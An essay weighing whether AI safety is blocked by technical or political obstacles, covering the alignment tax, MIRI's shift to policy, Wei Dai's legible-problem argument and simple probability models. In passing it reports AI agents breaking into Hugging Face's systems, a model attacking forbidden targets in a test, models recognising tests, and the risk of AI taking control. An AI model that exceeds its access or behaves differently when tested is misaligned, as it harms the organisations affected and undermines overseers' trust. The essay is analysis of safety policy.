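AI most resembles finance before 2008 in how much acting on a warning would cost the companies involved. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, but advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and staff at both companies own shares. Specialised AI could partly substitute for general systems. ControlAI praises its use in science and medicine in a statement, and a government could encourage it while restricting general systems. This would give a hospital the better scans it wants, but it would not satisfy an investor who expects one system to do most human work.

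AI has no deadline that pushes decision-makers to act on warnings. The well-known dates are for product launches and share sales, and they put pressure on the people who want more time. For example, Google signed its Pentagon contract before anyone had finished reading Alex Turner's proposals.

Extinction would harm everyone, including the developers, as in the ozone case. Smaller accidents are more like the finance case, because outsiders such as Hugging Face suffer much of the damage while the developer keeps the profits. An executive who thinks a small accident is likely and extinction very unlikely therefore has less reason to slow down than one who fears extinction most.

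The ozone treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which discouraged them from staying out. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in a similar way, though the US government was approving chip sales to China in 2026.

Independent tests and incident reports have more in common with the successes than a general slowdown does. They are fairly cheap, and Britain already has an institute to do the testing. The ozone campaign also began with spray cans, which were easy to replace, before governments took on refrigerators. But 13 years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty. A treaty that took as long after the extinction statement of May 2023 would come in 2036, and Jacob Coxon says AI's own developers fear the technology could wipe out humanity by 2030.

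## Is the obstacle social or technical?

Governments could ask manufacturers to give up CFCs partly because substitutes were ready or on the way. AI developers have no such substitute, since nobody has shown how to build systems far more capable than people safely and at little extra cost. Some people who fear AI think finding a way is most of the task. Others think researchers won't find one in time, so companies and governments must slow down or stop.

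The disagreement affects what people should ask for when they give a warning. If the obstacle is mainly technical, warning chief executives achieves little until somebody can offer them a better method, but if it is mainly social, they may already have better methods they aren't using.

### If safety were cheap

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, started a long argument on this subject in November 2025 with his essay *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. One reader replied that leaders already know about the danger, but that the only sure remedy, not building the technology, would require them to give up too much. "Find something cheap enough, and elites will magically understand alignment overnight," the reader wrote.

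Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the "alignment tax". A developer can pay it in money, time or capability.

Money is the simplest. A company with large revenues can afford measures such as OpenAI's new monitoring if it wants to.

How much a delay hurts a company depends on its competitors. If its nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks of extra testing leaves the company ahead, while four months puts it behind. The four-month delay would hurt much less if the rival had to run the same tests. A law that applies to every company can therefore make safety less of a competitive disadvantage without any new research.

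A safe system may also be less useful. A filter that blocks questions about deadly viruses will turn away some vaccine researchers, and an agent that must ask permission before every step works slowly. Customers might not notice if the safe version did 95% as much work as the unsafe one. If it did only half as much, a competitor could leave out the safeguards and sell a system that did twice as much work.

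The tax is sometimes negative, meaning that a safety measure makes the product better. To train a chatbot with human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use it to train the chatbot. This makes chatbots less offensive and more pleasant to use. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and Anthropic used a version in which an AI makes the comparisons, though no law required either company to do so. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* observes that the method is almost perfectly suited to building better products. That supports the idea that companies adopt safety measures that pay for themselves, but it is also a reason to doubt that those measures are the ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

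Companies also leave fairly cheap measures undone. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use at any of its competitors would score 59%. Each additional practice has been affordable for at least one developer, although adopting them all at once might be expensive. No company does the things that would earn the other 41 points.

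The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who says he used to think that solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight. He now thinks developers could remove much of the problem by doing about 40 known things, "none of which seem that hard". But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of these things companies have the time or desire to do.

Anthropic's published method for filtering dangerous requests and answers shows how social and technical obstacles mix. According to the essay, more than a year after Anthropic described the method, nobody had produced a version that other developers could just install, so each company's safety team had to build its own. Writing that software is ordinary engineering, but it remains undone because no single company gains much from doing it for everyone else.

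The head of CeSIA tells readers to discount his argument because his organisation lobbies policymakers. But the argument gets some independent support from the American cities that failed to adopt most of the cheap improvements they had tested themselves. A low price makes a measure easier for an organisation to adopt, but someone still has to make it part of the routine.

### If no method is good enough

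The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about two decades on the technical problem before it turned to politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began to work on alignment instead. In 2017 it started an ambitious engineering research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

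In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time.

In 2023, GPT-4 was more capable than some staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected, which suggested that less time was left for research. The public also took the danger more seriously than these staff had expected. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most visited page on Time magazine's website for a week. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

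MIRI wants the major governments to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people until humanity understands it far better. If they won't agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", meaning laws and technical arrangements that would let them shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI has said that such efforts are "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knows of is less likely to work.

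MIRI proposes a social remedy for what it sees as a technical problem. It wants to stop development because it thinks alignment is too hard to solve in the time available. If researchers found a reliable alignment method, most of its case for a halt would disappear. The head of CeSIA, by contrast, thinks the world could reduce the danger a good deal with methods it already has. Both lobby governments, but an official convinced by MIRI would want to close the projects down, while one convinced by the head of CeSIA might want to make companies adopt existing safeguards.

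CeSIA and MIRI also disagree about compromise. In CeSIA's view, a politician who makes companies adopt half of a list of safeguards has achieved something. MIRI fears that ordinary bargaining would weaken any law until it protected nobody. It believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change of priorities in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better suited to research in the long run. She believed the debate most lacked technical evidence, preferably from experiments, that would persuade government scientists and decision-makers inside the companies. She was therefore also proposing to influence policy, but through research.

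Another critic questioned the pessimism itself, estimating in a comment on the announcement that only ten or twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists at the end of the nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, until Einstein showed that their theories didn't need it. Alignment might look hopeless for a similar reason and then be solved quite suddenly.

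This is a fair criticism, because MIRI's failure is much better evidence about MIRI's methods than about everyone else's. But it gives little reason to keep developing AI at full speed. If nobody knows whether the necessary idea will take three years or thirty, more time is valuable, and only companies and governments can provide it.

### Problems that leaders can't see

Dai's own argument lies between these positions. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them, perhaps because it is hard to follow or falls in a common blind spot.

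1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or to allow its release, while they can see that a serious problem is unsolved.
2. They won't hold it back for a problem they can't see.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. So work on legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, and the most valuable work is making illegible problems legible.

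Suppose a company will release its AI once its researchers solve a legible problem, which will take two years. An illegible problem will take five. If more researchers join the work on the legible problem and solve it in one year, the company releases its AI a year sooner, and the illegible problem is unsolved either way. If those researchers instead convince the company's leaders that the illegible problem is real, the company waits five years and solves both. Dai therefore considers making a problem fully legible almost as good as solving it.

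A chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon is obviously a problem. Dai gave no illegible examples in the essay because he expected most readers to dismiss them. Elsewhere he worries that AI may become good at science and persuasion long before it becomes good at moral philosophy. People could then use it to carry out bad ideas very efficiently, and they might not notice, because judging an AI's philosophy is much harder than judging its code.

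Dai thinks MIRI has made itself vulnerable by concentrating on one danger, a misaligned AI that takes control. If someone appeared to solve that problem, politicians would see no reason for further delay, even though others remained. A reader of MIRI's announcement had raised a similar worry, adding that most people wouldn't be able to tell real progress from fake.

Several readers rejected Dai's first step. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so even a problem this easy to see apparently made no difference.

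This objection also counts against Dai's remedy. If leaders release systems despite problems they can see, revealing hidden problems doesn't delay the release, just as solving visible ones doesn't bring it forward. Dai answered that his argument still applies to any problems that do hold up a release. That is true, but it makes his conclusion much narrower.

OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is what Dai would expect, because the company held the model back for a fault it could see and released a successor once it thought it had dealt with the fault. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic can also see that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and they continue to work towards one. They seem to delay much more readily for a fault in the next product than for a problem that the whole field has not solved. If so, making a problem legible will achieve most when a particular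 model can also fail a test for it.

Dai got the idea from his dismay that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. A reader replied that Anthropic was unlikely to delay a model because this document was poor, so without Carlsmith the same AI would be released on the same day with worse instructions. A good deal of safety work probably also improves the product without affecting its release date, and Dai's argument gives no reason to avoid such work.

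Work on legible problems can also lead to progress on less legible ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback at OpenAI, argued that researchers need to learn how to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai doubts that learning the first leads to the second as reliably as Christiano hopes, and would ask him whether it might be safer to work on some even less visible problem. Another reader thought the best time to study a danger was just after it becomes visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

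Some problems may also be obscure because they don't matter. If people have discussed a problem for fifteen years and nobody can describe how it would cause a disaster, it is less likely to cause one. But this test might have dismissed some problems that turned out to be real, such as models that recognise when people are testing them. Dai and one of his readers suggested that leaders should at least know there may be problems they can't see. A chief executive doesn't have to understand moral philosophy to ask who has looked for dangers that aren't on the company's list.

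### Who decides what counts as safe?

Dai, MIRI and the companies all assume that people broadly agree on what a solution would be. The Gradient's essay disputes this. Nick Bostrom described alignment in an interview as "a technical problem", and Christiano defined it as getting an AI to try to do what a human wants. His definition makes the problem easier to work on because it leaves out which human and whether what that person wants is good. The essay points out that, in practice, private companies decide these questions. They have chosen to make their chatbots helpful, harmless and honest, and they find it easier to average people's opinions of what this means than to deal with real disagreement.

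Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal Science in 2023 that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values an AI should follow.

A military AI that did exactly what its commanders wanted would be aligned with them, but Alex Turner, who objected to Google's Pentagon contract, would not call it safe for the people it helped to spy on. Better engineering cannot settle that dispute, and might make the system more effective at what he feared.

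The Gradient's essay also argues that every route to extinction requires people to hand over power first, for example by letting algorithms run the electricity grid or make government policy. On this view, talk about how powerful AI will become adds to the danger by encouraging people to trust AI with more decisions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this argument less well, because nobody had given them access to its systems. But OpenAI chose to run them without their usual safeguards, so human decisions still played a large part in the break-in.

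Disagreement about values matters less for some dangers than for others. Even LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable. Whether an AI will let people switch it off is mostly a technical question, and people with very different politics could accept the same answer. But how much risk of extinction to accept in return for new medicines depends on values. An engineer may be able to estimate the risk, but that gives him no special right to accept it on everyone else's behalf.

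The essay says that alignment research is difficult and worth doing, and it doesn't ask companies to stop, so it is largely compatible with the other answers. It adds that even with a cheap and reliable method, governments would still have to decide who controls the result.

### Two chances multiplied

Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a sound method in time, and developers would adopt it with a chance of 50%. The chance of success is

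0.3 × 0.5 = 15%

Doubling the chance of finding a method, from 30% to 60%, makes the overall chance of success 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Doubling the chance of adoption, from 50% to 100%, gives 0.3 × 1, also 30%. Neither is the main obstacle in this example, because success requires both.

But improving the chance of finding a sound method can raise the chance of success further than improving the chance of adoption. If developers were certain to adopt any sound method, the chance of success would still be no more than 30%, because researchers might not find one. If researchers were certain to find one, it could reach 50%. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of finding a method raises the chance of success to 20%, while adding ten to the chance of adoption raises it only to 18%. It is better to work on the smaller chance if both are equally easy to improve, though they rarely are.

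Real plans depend on more than two conditions. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and says that the whole plan fails if any one of them fails. Eight independent conditions that are each 90% likely would all hold only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The essay recommends plans with alternatives. Two independent methods, each with a 30% chance of being sound, would give a 51% chance that at least one worked, and the chance of success in the earlier example would rise from 15% to about 26%.

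The example so far assumes that everything is lost if there is no sound method. MIRI would object that the world could also refuse to build the technology. Let *m* be the chance of a sound method, *a* the chance that developers adopt it, and *s* the chance that governments or companies hold back if there isn't one. Then

chance of success = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

The table shows how much success improves when *a* or *s* rises by ten percentage points.

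| Chance of a sound method | Gain from more adoption | Gain from more willingness to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 points | 4 points |
| 30% | 3 points | 7 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless should therefore put almost all their effort into seeking a halt, as MIRI decided to do, while someone who thinks an alignment method is likely should care more about getting companies to use it. These two people may agree completely about how politics works and still want different policies. The table leaves out how hard each improvement would be, and persuading companies to adopt a cheap method is surely easier than persuading them to stop.

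### Why the chances affect each other

Multiplying the two chances treats them as separate, but changing one often changes the other. For example, if engineers halved the cost of a method, the chance that developers adopt it might rise from 50% to 70%. The chance of success would then rise from 15% to 21%, even though researchers had discovered nothing new.

Clearer evidence can help with both the technical and the social obstacles. If a test shows a model attacking forbidden targets, researchers learn what to fix, and an official has something to show a minister. Thiergart wanted MIRI to do more research partly for the second reason.

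A slowdown can also help with both research and adoption. Suppose it gave researchers enough extra time to raise their chance of finding a technical solution from 30% to 45%, and required every competitor to use the solution, which raised the chance of adoption from 50% to 80%. The extra time alone would add 7.5 points to the chance of success, and the requirement alone would add 9. Together they would raise it from 15% to 36%, a gain of 21 points.

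A method that removes only the visible symptoms can also do harm, because it might make leaders confident enough to release a system that is still dangerous. In the formula, such an unsound method would lower *s*, the chance of holding back. This is another form of Dai's worry, and it is strongest for methods that are cheap and make the product look well behaved.

### What political will would buy

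In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described four situations that differ in how much the world is willing to give up for safety. In outline they are:

| Plan | Who is willing to make sacrifices | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, under a strong agreement that they enforce | Years |
| B | The American government, without such an agreement | A year or more |
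| C | The leading company, which gives up its lead over competitors | Months |
| D | Perhaps ten people inside each company | Very little |

Researchers in Plan D may start out knowing as much as those in Plan A, but they can use only the few measures that their employer will tolerate and that they can finish before the next release. In Plan A they can also try more demanding measures, check whether they worked, and start again if they didn't. The value of a technical idea therefore depends on which plan its inventor ends up in. For example, an idea that needs three years of testing is almost worthless in Plan D, even if it would be very useful in Plan A.

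According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, Greenblatt tentatively put the risk that AI takes control at about 45% under Plan D (roughly today's world) and 7% under Plan A. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. The political will to move from Plan D to Plan A would then remove 58% of the risk, down from 84% on his earlier figures.

These estimates are rough, since they are one person's judgements and his figure for the best case nearly tripled in less than a year. But even the less optimistic version suggests that someone who works on the technical problem himself thinks political will greatly affects the risk. It also suggests that more than two-fifths of the risk would remain even if governments did almost everything safety researchers ask of them.

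In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, with Greenblatt among the contributors, turned Plan A into a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. It depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

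Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed this with Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if they had enough time, but that they won't have enough on the present course. He is more optimistic than MIRI about the technical problem, but his view of what governments should do first is fairly similar.

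A technical discovery could also undo a political agreement. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that someone might find a training method so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would then miss it. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they restrict research on nuclear weapons. A member of the project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether companies' systems were safe. The scenario does include attempts to slow the discovery of better methods, but these rely on openness, so each side would know what the other was doing.

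### What would favour each answer

People who hold these views can say in advance what they expect to see.

- The obstacle is mainly technical: Developers should adopt new safety methods within months when they are cheap, without any law, and neglect the expensive ones. Somebody could test this by producing a free, ready-made version of Anthropic's filter. If most developers were using it a year later, the cost of building it had been holding them back. If few were, cost was not the main reason.
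- The obstacle is mainly social, because no method is adequate: Attempts to align successive models should keep failing in similar ways. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed to test each model for misalignment, go back to an earlier stage of training when they find it, and try again. If they kept failing consistently, they would change plans and explain why alignment "doesn't seem tractable". Such an announcement would be strong evidence for MIRI's view, since the company has so much to lose by making it. Methods that continued to work on more capable models would count against MIRI, though it could say that the real test comes only with systems smarter than people.
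- Leaders act on the problems they can see: Releases should follow soon after developers fix the faults that held them up, and later accidents should come mostly from dangers that nobody had checked for. Incident reports could show this if companies had to state whether each cause was on their list before release. The evidence from Anthropic's break-ins is mixed, because its checks before release missed the misalignment, as Dai would expect, but employees had also dismissed some alerts.
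- The division itself is misleading: Disputes should continue after engineers agree that a system does what its developer wants. If independent evaluators passed a model and people then argued mostly about who should control it, that would support The Gradient's essay. If people with opposing politics accepted the evaluators' verdict and lost interest, the technical part of the problem would turn out to have been the larger one.
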